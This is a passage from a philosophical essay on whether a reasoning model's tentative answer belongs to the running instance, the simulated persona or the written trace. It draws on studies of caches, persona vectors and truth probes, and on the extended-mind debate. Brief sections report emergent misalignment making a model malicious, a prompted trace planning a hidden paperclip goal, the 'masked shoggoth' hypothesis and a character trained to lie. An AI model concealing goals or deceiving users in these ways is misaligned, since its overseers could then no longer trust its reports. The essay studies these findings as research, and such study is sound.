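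They describe the move in two ways. First, each server might have its own virtual instance, with the later one beginning by reconstructing the computational history of the earlier one. In that case, the instance that first favoured 100 stops at the move, and a successor with a copy of its state writes "Wait". Second, a single virtual instance might continue across the servers, with the service rebuilding its internal states from time to time. They find this plausible because the weights are the same and the rebuilt cache is extremely similar. In that case, the instance that wrote 100 also corrects it, although the service rebuilt its state from the text in between.

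The rebuild also limits their case against Birch, in which they describe the attention links as far richer than anything the transcript could preserve. If the same network can reconstruct the links from the transcript, the links can't contain information about this conversation that the transcript lacks. In a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, the size that *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* gives for Qwen3.5, a hundred tokens carry at most about 1,800 bits. The network uses its weights to compute the millions of numbers in the cache from those bits.

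Birch could take this as support for his view that the text is what lasts, but recovering the state at "is" from the text requires the same weights. Without the network, a reader can see that the answer was 100 but can't recover the probabilities the network gave, 70% for "100" and only 10% for "96". While a trace is running on one server, later passes use the stored activations directly instead of rebuilding them from the words.

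### When another model takes over

A different model can't use the old cache, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. The new model has to process the transcript with its own weights. Beckmann and Butlin imagine switching models after the words "His hunger" in the rabbit poem. The new model has the words but not the old model's plan for "rabbit", so it might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit".

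Keeling and Street conclude that one conversation can host several minds in succession. Switching models replaces every internal state at once, and no reason or evidence brings about the replacement. Some contents, such as the topic of the conversation, will probably recur in the new model's states, but many won't. Keeling and Street count this against threads and in favour of virtual instances. They allow that someone could disagree, because brain surgery might conceivably do something similar to a person who survives it. They also leave open whether a sufficiently similar model, such as a smaller one trained to imitate the first, could preserve continuity.

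If one model writes "so the answer is 100" and another continues with "Wait" and changes it to 96, the thread's answer has changed, but on Beckmann and Butlin's view no single mind has changed its answer. The first model's instance held 100 and never gave it up, while the second model's instance may have favoured 96 from the moment it processed the question. The transcript could still be identical to one in which a single model corrected itself.

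Congdon also considers a more extreme case, in which a service alternates between two models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, token by token. He hasn't tried it, but he strongly expects the result would be coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at a very small scale, with each token coming from the text so far and whichever weights produced that token. On this view, nothing that holds the tentative answer 100 would last for a whole sentence.

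Coherent text would show only that two models can each continue the other's words sensibly, as people can when they take turns telling a story. It wouldn't show that a model working alone has no states that last from one token to the next. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment suggests that it does have such states, since changing stored activations changed what the model later wrote.

### Beliefs that differ from run to run

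If tentative answers belong to running instances, two runs of the same model should be able to hold different answers to the same question. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested something close to this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They began from interpretationism, on which, if a model has a degree of belief about a question, a single number should predict its answers to many differently worded requests.

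The study used nine models and three tasks, with 500 cases per task. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game with secret roles, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had produced the higher average result.

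Every case came with 16 requests. Three were for a probability estimate, given as a number, on a verbal scale or as a choice of range. The other 13 were for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 covered four probability cut-offs, each expressed in three ways. For a cut-off of 20%, in one version the model was to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another version offered a bet that would win 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. The third counted missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who only maximizes the expected result would make the same decision in all three versions.

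Smolin and Wilder wrote $z$ for the model's hidden degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and assumed that it affects each decision through

$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of "yes" to request $j$. The fitted numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set where the model's cut-off lies and how sharply its behaviour changes there. If they were 2.77 and 2 for a screening decision, for instance, the model would recommend screening about 16% of the time at a belief of 0.1, half the time at 0.2 and 94% of the time at 0.5. They required $\beta_j$ to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some restriction of this kind, a single number could in principle encode almost any behaviour.

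They then inferred $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time (chance is 50%) and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. For the strongest models, the method still worked well on subjects and ways of posing the decision that it had not been fitted to. Asking one of these models for a probability just once gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of using all its other answers. Weaker models often said yes only at a higher probability when the decision was posed as a bet, but the strongest models largely did not.

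These results make degrees of belief useful for describing capable models, but they don't show what the beliefs belong to. To investigate that, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each subject and had each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about every case five separate times without asking it to commit to a number. After each of these reasoning prefixes, they asked for a probability and sampled five separate answers. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers for each model and subject.

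They then measured how much of the variation among answers to the same case went with the prefix. Suppose there are only two prefixes for a case and two answers after each. The answers after one prefix are 20% and 40%, and those after the other are 40% and 60%. The four answers average 40%, and their variance, the average squared distance from that figure, is

$$\frac{20^2 + 0^2 + 0^2 + 20^2}{4} = 200$$

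The two prefixes average 30% and 50%, each 10 points from the overall mean of 40%, so the difference between them accounts for a variance of 100, half the total. The prefix would have explained all of the variance if both answers had been 30% after one prefix and 50% after the other, and none of it if each prefix had led to one answer of 20% and one of 60%.

In the experiment, typically about half of the variation in the model's probability answers came from differences between the reasoning prefixes. Two runs of one model that begin with the same case can therefore come to hold different degrees of belief, depending on how their reasoning went. The other half came from differences after the prefix, where the five answers could diverge further because the model was told to reason before giving a probability.

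Smolin and Wilder also sampled 20 prefixes per case and put all 16 requests after each one. They predicted the decisions from the likelihood answers and vice versa, using answers that followed either the same prefix or a different one for the same case. Answers from a different prefix usually improved the predictions, which fits the idea that runs of one model produce largely similar judgments. Answers from the same prefix generally improved them more, sometimes substantially.

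This supports assigning a passing answer to a run rather than to the weights, which every run shares. It doesn't show whether the answer belongs to the run's activations or to its text, because runs with different prefixes differ in both. In the test with 20 prefixes, the researchers replayed each prefix as text before every request, so the model could recover whatever made the answers agree by processing that text. Separating activations from text would require changing one while keeping the other fixed, as Beckmann and Butlin did with the cache. The results also don't rule out the persona. If a prefix portrays someone growing suspicious of a player, a network that writes that character consistently would also give answers that agree.

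## The persona as holder: a character who is thinking the problem through

A language model's network predicts its training text better if it infers from the words so far what sort of person is writing, because the people who wrote that text disagreed about many things and no single set of beliefs would predict it well. If the price trace portrays a character inferred in this way, 100 is that character's answer and not necessarily the network's.

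### Many authors in one network

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on a made-up encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of claims, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article was a list of ten claims by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and had it write new ones. About 31% of the new articles fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. After five claims, a probe identified the author's type from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it wrote as that type 89% of the time.

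Andreas concludes that we should not expect such a network as a whole to believe any particular claim. Beliefs exist only for the authors it models in a given text, and no particular author is fixed at the start. If the text so far is "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and the random draw picks "sentient", a plausible continuation has to come from someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient. Similarly, the draw after "so the answer is" determines which character the rest of the trace is about, so the character who thinks the price is 100 may not exist until "100" is drawn.

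In another of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who is about to see a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum for the first time. GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and then that Pat is wrong because there is no air resistance. The mistake is Pat's, although the network that wrote it could also produce the correct physics. The 100 in the price trace might be the same kind of mistake, but a trace has no narrator, so the mistake and the correction appear in the same voice.

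The best-known version of this picture comes from "Simulators", a 2022 blog post by a writer using the name Janus. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) acknowledges drawing heavily on the post. It calls the network and its sampling step a simulator, and the characters they produce simulacra. It compares the simulator to a performer in improvised theatre, because the simulator has no script and no single role chosen in advance. The simulator begins with many possible characters and narrows them down as the text grows.

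They were mainly discussing networks that had only learned to predict text. The Assistant, the character that later training selects, still has some human habits. Marks and colleagues report that when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". An Assistant with such habits could easily inherit a common human mistake about percentages too.

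### What the written steps are a record of

If the simulator picture is right, asking a model to reason step by step produces the behaviour of a simulated reasoner, but the steps may not describe how the network reaches its answer. A novelist can write out a detective's deductions after deciding who did it. Models have sometimes done better after seeing worked examples with wrong reasoning than after seeing some carefully written ones, which would be odd if models reached their answers simply by following the reasoning they write.

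On some tasks, a model does better when it writes out its working than when it has been trained to answer at once, and the benefit remains if someone paraphrases the working or writes part of it by hand. So the model seems to use the text to reason, much as a person does when thinking aloud.

These two positions are partly compatible, because the character's written steps can also be steps the network depends on to reach its answer. If later forward passes use the 120 and 24 in the trace to produce 96, the character's subtraction is also part of the network's computation. The trace doesn't show how the network got from "20% of 120" to "24", since that happened inside a forward pass. A reader who takes the steps as the character's reasoning may be right about the character and still know little about that pass.

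### Twenty questions and an unwritten answer

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how little a character may have settled. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. They argue that the chatbot, unlike a person, doesn't pick an object and stick to it. It produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, and many objects remain possible.

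The test is to have the chatbot reveal the object, and then to regenerate that reply from the same point. Sometimes it names a different object that also fits every answer. Suppose the answers so far leave a horse at 50%, a cow at 30% and a goat at 20%. Two regenerated replies will then disagree with probability

$$1 - (0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.62$$

If the chatbot had really thought of a horse at the start, an honest reply would be "a horse" every time.

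A novelist can give a character a secret before deciding what the secret is, and a persona's tentative answer can be undecided in the same way. A trace might contain "I think I have it, but let me check" before any number appears. If 70% of continuations from that point give 100 and 10% give 96, the character has claimed to have an answer, but nothing yet makes that answer 100 rather than 96.

An unwritten answer may sometimes be settled, since activations can favour a particular word in advance, as they did with "rabbit" before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the line. The regeneration test is better at ruling out a settled answer than at establishing one. If a hundred continuations all give 96, the character may have had 96 in mind, or the question may have only one answer that a competent reasoner would reach. A fairer test would compare continuations with and without "I think I have it" to see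 whether that claim changes the proportion of each answer.

Shanahan and colleagues note in passing that a chatbot playing twenty questions could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. A reasoning trace can record an answer in the same way. Once the trace contains "so the answer is 100", every continuation is about a character who has given 100 as the answer.

The sentence leaves the character's attitude open. It fits someone who is sure of 100, someone trying it out, and someone who always checks first answers. If the next word is "Wait", the last two become more likely, and the reader understands the earlier sentence differently. This is normal in fiction, where a later chapter can reveal what a character was thinking all along, but it is awkward if the persona is supposed to hold the tentative answer, because a believer's confidence at a given moment shouldn't depend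 on which word is randomly sampled afterwards.

### How a network represents personas

Several experiments suggest that at least some characters have a counterpart in the network. Without one, a character would be a poor candidate for holding anything. Beckmann and Butlin review work on persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Chen and colleagues found some of these by prompting a model to show a trait, prompting it to suppress that trait, and taking the difference in activations. Adding the malice vector made a model behave maliciously, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

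Persona vectors also help explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. One such model proposed inviting Hitler to a dinner party, though its training examples contained nothing about dinner parties. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the malicious dispositions were already in the weights, and that a shift along the persona vector gave access to them.

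Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the averages differed most. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B, which is still few for a space with thousands of dimensions. The main direction ran from roles close to the trained Assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles like ghost and demon. It also worked in the versions of these networks from before assistant training, so part of this structure predates the Assistant.

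Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from shallower roles. A persona is a stable profile that a model tends to return to and is hard to move out of, like the Assistant or the malicious persona of emergent misalignment. By this definition there is no Charles Darwin persona, although many models can play Darwin. They admit that there is still limited evidence that personas occupy separate regions rather than blending into one another.

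They propose two ways to define a mind by its persona. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a running instance during which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce that persona in any conversation. The model-persona view has the same problem with tentative answers as the weights do, because one mind spread across many conversations could hold both 100 and 96. The instance-persona view avoids this problem, but the mind it identifies in the price trace is hard to distinguish from the running instance unless the persona changes partway through.

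### Preferences and truth that depend on the role

A persona could have its own machinery for judging things, or it could share the network's. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, investigated this with preferences. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks to choose between, and worked out from the choices a score for how much each model favoured each task. They then trained a probe to predict the score from activations:

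$$\hat{\mu} = w^{\top}x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $\hat{\mu}$ is the predicted score, and $w$, called the preference vector, is the direction along which the score rises. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

The vector came from the ordinary Assistant, but its scores changed with the persona. In Gemma, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points below harmless ones under the Assistant, but 1.15 points above them when a prompt made the model play an evil persona. Scores from a comparison probe, trained on a separate network that only encoded the text, did not reverse, so the words of the conversation don't easily explain the change. Adding the vector at one task and subtracting it at the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to 95%, on average across six personas.

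The sharing is only partial. The Assistant's vector predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of just 0.24, although that is notable because the two personas' preferences correlate at −0.15. Still, the results are evidence against the network having separate machinery for each character. It seems to have a shared way of marking things as good, and the current persona affects which things it marks.

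Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found something similar for truth. They trained a classifier on activations from Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Their margin is the factual answer's score minus the other answer's score, summed over all the questions. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on whether sound travels through the vacuum of space, that question adds 5. A negative total means that the classifier scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

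An early version of the classifier failed when its margin turned negative after a short exchange in which the model agreed to give opposite answers because it was "opposite day". Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a more robust version on data that included opposite-day examples. They then had the model process a conversation in which a chatbot gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed. In a scripted argument between two chatbots, one claiming consciousness and one denying it, the readings alternated with the speaker. Science-fiction stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect.

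Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play rather than a deeper change in what the model knows. They didn't establish that the representations cause the answers. But the swings make it hard to find the network's own view of the price by reading a truth direction at "100", because a high score might mean that the network represents the claim as true, or that it represents the claim as true for the character now writing.

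### Whether a model playing Darwin believes in the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether what a character claims differs from what the network represents as true. They used 15 personas, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, a view held by Darwin's contemporaries. They compared these with false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

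They produced the personas in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in several ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the character. They also used biographical examples, training on 300 questions answered in character, and a deeper method called Open Character Training, which trains on a written description of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they tested emergently misaligned models on other falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities.

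Probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements gave each claim a score, adjusted so that typical false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The researchers also put the false claim in the model's mouth and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another test asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
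|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

With the prompt alone, the model identified itself as the character every time, but its representation of truth changed little. The model trained on in-character answers often withdrew a claim when challenged while still speaking as the character. The period's beliefs did have some effect, as this model defended a falsehood 14% of the time if the character would have believed it and only 0.5% of the time if the character would have rejected it.

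So a character can assert something fluently while the network still represents it as false, and deeper training can narrow the gap. This seems to conflict with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found, but the two experiments were very different. Theirs replayed long conversations and asked about the subject of those conversations, often the model itself, while the other mostly used settled facts and short statements. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that probes may pick up how plausible or coherent a statement is.

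Neither experiment measured a slip in arithmetic. In such a test, a low truth score for "the final price is 100" when the trace asserts it would be good evidence that only the character had that answer. A high score would be less conclusive, because the character and the network could both have it. A low score is less likely here than with Darwin, because developers train the Assistant to be right and the network has no role description that includes getting percentages wrong.

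### Pretending to be a reasoner and being one

Sturgeon and colleagues relate their experiment to a distinction they find in Chalmers, between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realized it. For calculation, there is little difference between the two. An actor who improvises the part of an accountant, works out 20% of 120 and says "24" has done some arithmetic, even if the rest was pretence. A wrong belief is easier to fake, because the actor can say 100 while knowing better, but can't reliably produce correct answers to new sums without something that works them out. So there is more reason to think that something really reached 96 than that something really believed 100.

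Keeling and Street think that characters in conversations with users really have beliefs, and they defend this by contrasting them with characters in Dungeons and Dragons. Suppose Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move by asking what the queen wants, but he can predict it just as well by asking what Roberta wants and how she understands the queen. The second approach also explains what happens when Roberta breaks character. The players' minds are enough to explain the game, so there's no need to attribute minds to the queen and the bard as well. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta, because the network has no coherent psychology of its own, so the character's mind is needed to explain what the chatbot says.

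They also compare characters with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways who separately guessed at Wilson's opinions would have no reason to agree, because the ball never corrects them. A chatbot's character replies, so two users who made the same wrong guess about its opinions would both find out they were wrong.

Part of this carries over to a trace, since two readers who predict how the reasoner will continue after "so the answer is 100" can both check their predictions against the text. The comparison with Roberta is more of a problem, because Keeling and Street's case for the character depends on the network having no answer of its own. If the activations turn out to favour 100 in a way that the network uses, then the network does have an answer, and by their reasoning the character is no longer needed as an extra believer.

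Fictionalists hold that the character's answer is only part of a fiction. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless because nobody with communicative intentions produces them, but they have meaning within a game of make-believe. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger if the audience uses it that way, whatever the farmer intended. People can also learn real facts through such games, as when someone who imagines Italy as a boot learns that Crotone is on its arch. Likewise, a user can learn the price from a reply of 96 without supposing that anybody asserted it. Mallory limits the claim to the chatbots of the time and doesn't deny that networks contain representations.

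Fictionalism works better for replies than for traces. Make-believe requires someone to imagine, and a user who reads only the final answer, 96, never imagines anyone saying 100. If nobody reads the trace, 100 is not the character's answer in any game of make-believe. Yet the model's later passes still take the trace's words as input, and fictionalism doesn't explain what the words do there.

### What might be behind the character

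Marks and colleagues set out a range of views about what the network is when it produces the Assistant. At one end, the masked shoggoth view, named after an alien monster from horror fiction, holds that the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. The network could think the price is 96 all along while the Assistant says 100. At the other end, the operating system view holds that the network has no goals of its own and runs the character as a computer runs a simulation. On that view, if anyone thinks the price is 100, it is the character.

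Other positions fall in between. A simple mechanism might select among personas without having much of a mind itself, which Marks and colleagues call the router view. Another persona might be playing the Assistant. Or the network might be following the plot of a story in which the Assistant is only one character, such as the familiar story of a solver who makes a mistake and then catches it.

The evidence is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it continued with fragments of a computer file. This looks more like text prediction than the behavior of a hidden agent with its own plans, and Keeling and Street use it to argue against such an agent, known as the shoggoth. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences shared by all personas and found no clear sign of one.

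A result from Marks and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a neutral simulator. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability question and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the outcome that led to the harmless question 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the poisoning request 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Before assistant training, the same network chose the two outcomes about equally often in experiments of this kind. The shoggoth view can explain this as the network's own preference, and the operating system view as the Assistant's traits carrying over into other characters. On either view, the character and the network are less separate than the theatre comparison suggests.

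### One reasoner or several

Even if 100 is a character's answer, that character may not be the Assistant who gives the reply. The two seem to disagree in a case Marks and colleagues describe, in which they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The trace contained the calculation and the conclusion that the equation was correct. The reply began with a statement that it was incorrect, followed by a reversal and an apology. They guess that the network has conflicting information about a single character, who is knowledgeable but tends to answer "No" to questions that look like tricks. However, two characters, one in the trace and one in the reply, would produce the same text.

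In another of their examples, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's trace, which mentioned being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock aim of AI villains, and then gave the user an ordinary, helpful reply. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training gave the model this goal. The network appears to have treated the trace as a character's private thoughts and filled them in from stories about AI. Because the opening was unusual, the example shows that a network can treat a trace this way but doesn't show that it usually does.

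A trace might also contain several voices, one proposing answers and another checking them. The scripted argument about consciousness shows that a network's representations can follow such a change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues saw a smaller shift of the same kind in a conversation where the model had made wild claims about chakras and called itself a god. When they added an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier statements, the factuality readings moved part of the way back. This is fairly close to what happens after "Wait" in a trace. However, each result comes from a single replayed conversation with clearly marked turns, whereas a trace has no speaker labels.

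On Beckmann and Butlin's distinction, a proposer and a checker would most likely be two shallow roles within one Assistant persona, so the same mind could hold both answers. A real switch of personas is also possible. Marks and colleagues imagine a network trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to make Alice, a well-informed character, lie. Or, whenever the subject comes up, it might switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who therefore isn't lying. Similarly, in the price trace, a careless character could write 100 and a careful one could take over at "Wait", in which case the careless one would never have given up 100.

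## The trace as holder: written text as external memory

When a model writes "so the answer is 100", the sentence stays in the trace after the forward passes that produced it have ended, even if the character who wrote it moves on to 96 or another character takes over. This is a reason to think that the trace itself holds the tentative answer, as a notebook holds an address. Philosophers have argued for almost thirty years about whether a notebook can be part of somebody's mind, and much of that argument applies to traces.

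### Otto's notebook

The argument began with Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

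This reasoning relies on what philosophers now call the parity principle, which says that if something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the thinking. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, it would count as thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

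An opponent could say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what Otto does, as would explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but whose notebook says 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and only the notebooks can explain why he and Otto go to different places.

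Four features make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically endorses what he reads, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that the last feature is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, point out that all four are generalizations from the examples, with no theory behind them. A case that lacks one of them may therefore still count.

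### The four conditions and "so the answer is 100"

The trace seems to pass the test of constant use easily, because every later pass depends on the whole text, either directly or through the key-value cache, whereas Otto could forget to look in his notebook. However, attention can give a line almost no weight, so a line can always be available and hardly ever affect anything. Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal causal impact on the answer.

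Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, put a number on easy access. They studied agents built on language models and asked how often such an agent can afford to consult a memory during one step of reasoning. If lookups may take up at most a share $\beta$ of the total time, the limit is

$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{r}{c}$$

where $r$ is the time one step of reasoning takes and $c$ is the time one lookup takes. With $\beta = 0.1$ and steps of one second, a memory in the same computer process takes about 0.00012 seconds per lookup and allows about 950 lookups per step. A remote database that takes 0.31 seconds allows 0.36, so the agent can't afford even one. Finding a page in a notebook takes longer than a step of thought, and Khan and Lipizzi therefore class Otto's notebook as long-term rather than working memory. A trace is faster than any of these, since taking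 in the text is part of computing the next token.

Even so, a model can overlook text in its context. Khan and Lipizzi note that models often miss facts in the middle of long texts. This could matter for a tentative answer thousands of tokens back, but hardly for an answer of 100 written just before "Wait". Fast access also doesn't guarantee that a model will use its memory. In one of their experiments, agents saved up to 17 items in a very fast memory but read from it only once per run.

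Automatic endorsement is much more doubtful. Clark's later version of the conditions, which Adams and Aizawa list and then attack in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, requires that the information not usually be subject to critical scrutiny. When a model writes "Wait" in its trace, it begins exactly that kind of scrutiny. Otto doesn't read "53rd Street" in his own handwriting and then work out from scratch whether it is true. Most checks in traces end in the same answer, but an answer that survives a check still wasn't endorsed automatically.

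Other numbers in the price trace meet this condition better. The subtraction uses the 120 and the 24, and no step in the trace rechecks them. If any entries in the trace work like Otto's address, these do, but they are not the model's answer. The model may still replace a tentative answer, so an account of settled beliefs fits it poorly.

Clark and Chalmers could adapt their account to cover guesses. If Otto's notebook said "53rd Street?", he would automatically treat the address as a guess when he read it and perhaps ask a passer-by, so he might have an extended suspicion instead of an extended belief. But the line in the trace is a flat statement with no question mark, so if 100 is only a guess at that point, that has to show in how the network treats the line.

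Past endorsement depends on the network as well. The network favoured "100" when it wrote the line, since it gave "100" a probability of 70%, though whether a network consciously endorses anything is a separate and very difficult question. If the probability had been 10% and the random draw had picked "100" anyway, the trace would contain the same word without the endorsement. Inserted text also lacks this endorsement. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had slipped into his notebook, but don't give a definite answer.

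### A store, or a network together with its text

In the original argument, Otto, not his notebook, believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Similarly, "the trace holds the answer" could mean two things, neither of which makes the trace by itself the believer. It could mean that the trace merely stores the answer, as the textbook contains 96 without believing anything about the price. Or it could mean that the trace belongs to a coupled system, consisting of the running instance and its text, and that this whole system holds 100. Clark and Chalmers similarly think Otto himself is best regarded as an extended system of body and notebook.

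Two servers with the same weights can closely parallel Otto and Twin Otto. Suppose each has just received a trace but hasn't yet run the network on it. One trace ends with "so the answer is 100" and the other with "so the answer is 96". The servers differ only in their text. If Otto believes the address while his notebook is closed, perhaps one coupled system already holds 100 and the other 96. That seems a strong claim about machines that haven't computed anything yet, and Clark and Chalmers leave open whether a reader believes the contents of a page before reading it. Once the servers have processed the traces, their activations differ too, so the text is no longer the only possible explanation for what each writes next.

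*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) compares a real language-model system with Otto. The system, "Digital Andy", combined OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a database of about 980,000 words of Clark's writings. When a user asked a question, a separate program found the passages closest to it in meaning and put them in the model's input.

One worry was that the database might be redundant, because the model had already learned some of Clark's work and, when prompted to impersonate him, did nearly as well on some questions without the database. Smart and colleagues answer by imagining that Inga has a notebook too. The notebook plays a part in her belief if she relies on it, even if she could have remembered the address, but not if she reads it and then goes by her memory anyway.

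They found it harder to dismiss the fact that the separate program, rather than the model, started every search for passages, whereas Otto looks things up himself. They concluded that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, although not all three of them agree about how much this matters.

That objection applies less to a reasoning trace. The network generated the line, and its own attention heads select what to use from it, although outside software appends each token to the text and runs the network again. The redundancy worry is more serious. Besides the word "100", the running instance has cached activations from the earlier word "is", where it already favoured 100. If later passes rely on those activations and hardly use the word itself, the trace is like a notebook that Inga carries but doesn't consult.

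### Whether close coupling is enough

Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that something is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with one. They illustrate it with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, the nerves that make a muscle contract interact closely with the muscle, but they aren't part of it. To tell whether something is part of a thinker, one first needs an account of what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa propose that a cognitive process must involve content that doesn't derive from convention. The word "dog" refers to dogs because of a convention among English speakers, while a thought about dogs needs no such convention. The writing in Otto's notebook has only conventional meaning, and the same seems true of the words in a trace.

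Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies that it would be just as silly to ask why one neuron in a monkey's brain thought there was a spiral in front of it, since parts of thinkers don't think by themselves. Coupling is supposed to make the notebook part of a system that thinks, without making the notebook a thinker. He adds that even if only certain things are fit to be parts of minds, something has to determine which mind each part belongs to, and it is hard to see what could do that except some kind of coupling. This defends the coupled system but doesn't support the view that the trace alone has an answer.

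Adams and Aizawa's demand for unconventional content also has the odd consequence that a trace would come closer to meeting it the less its words kept their English meanings. If the network uses "100" just as English speakers do, its meaning is conventional. But if training has given "100" some other function in the network's calculations, nobody agreed on that function, so it isn't conventional in the same way. Adams and Aizawa could reply that the unconventional meaning belongs to the network's activations and not to the token.

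In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams (a different Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. But as well as tight coupling, they require the system to engage in a kind of meaningful activity for which it takes responsibility as a whole. By that standard, a model's "Wait" supports the case for a coupled system, since going back over a line and correcting it looks like taking responsibility for it. On Clark and Chalmers's account, however, it counts against the coupled system, because it shows that the model didn't automatically endorse what it had written.

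### Phone numbers, word pairs and a thinker without a notebook

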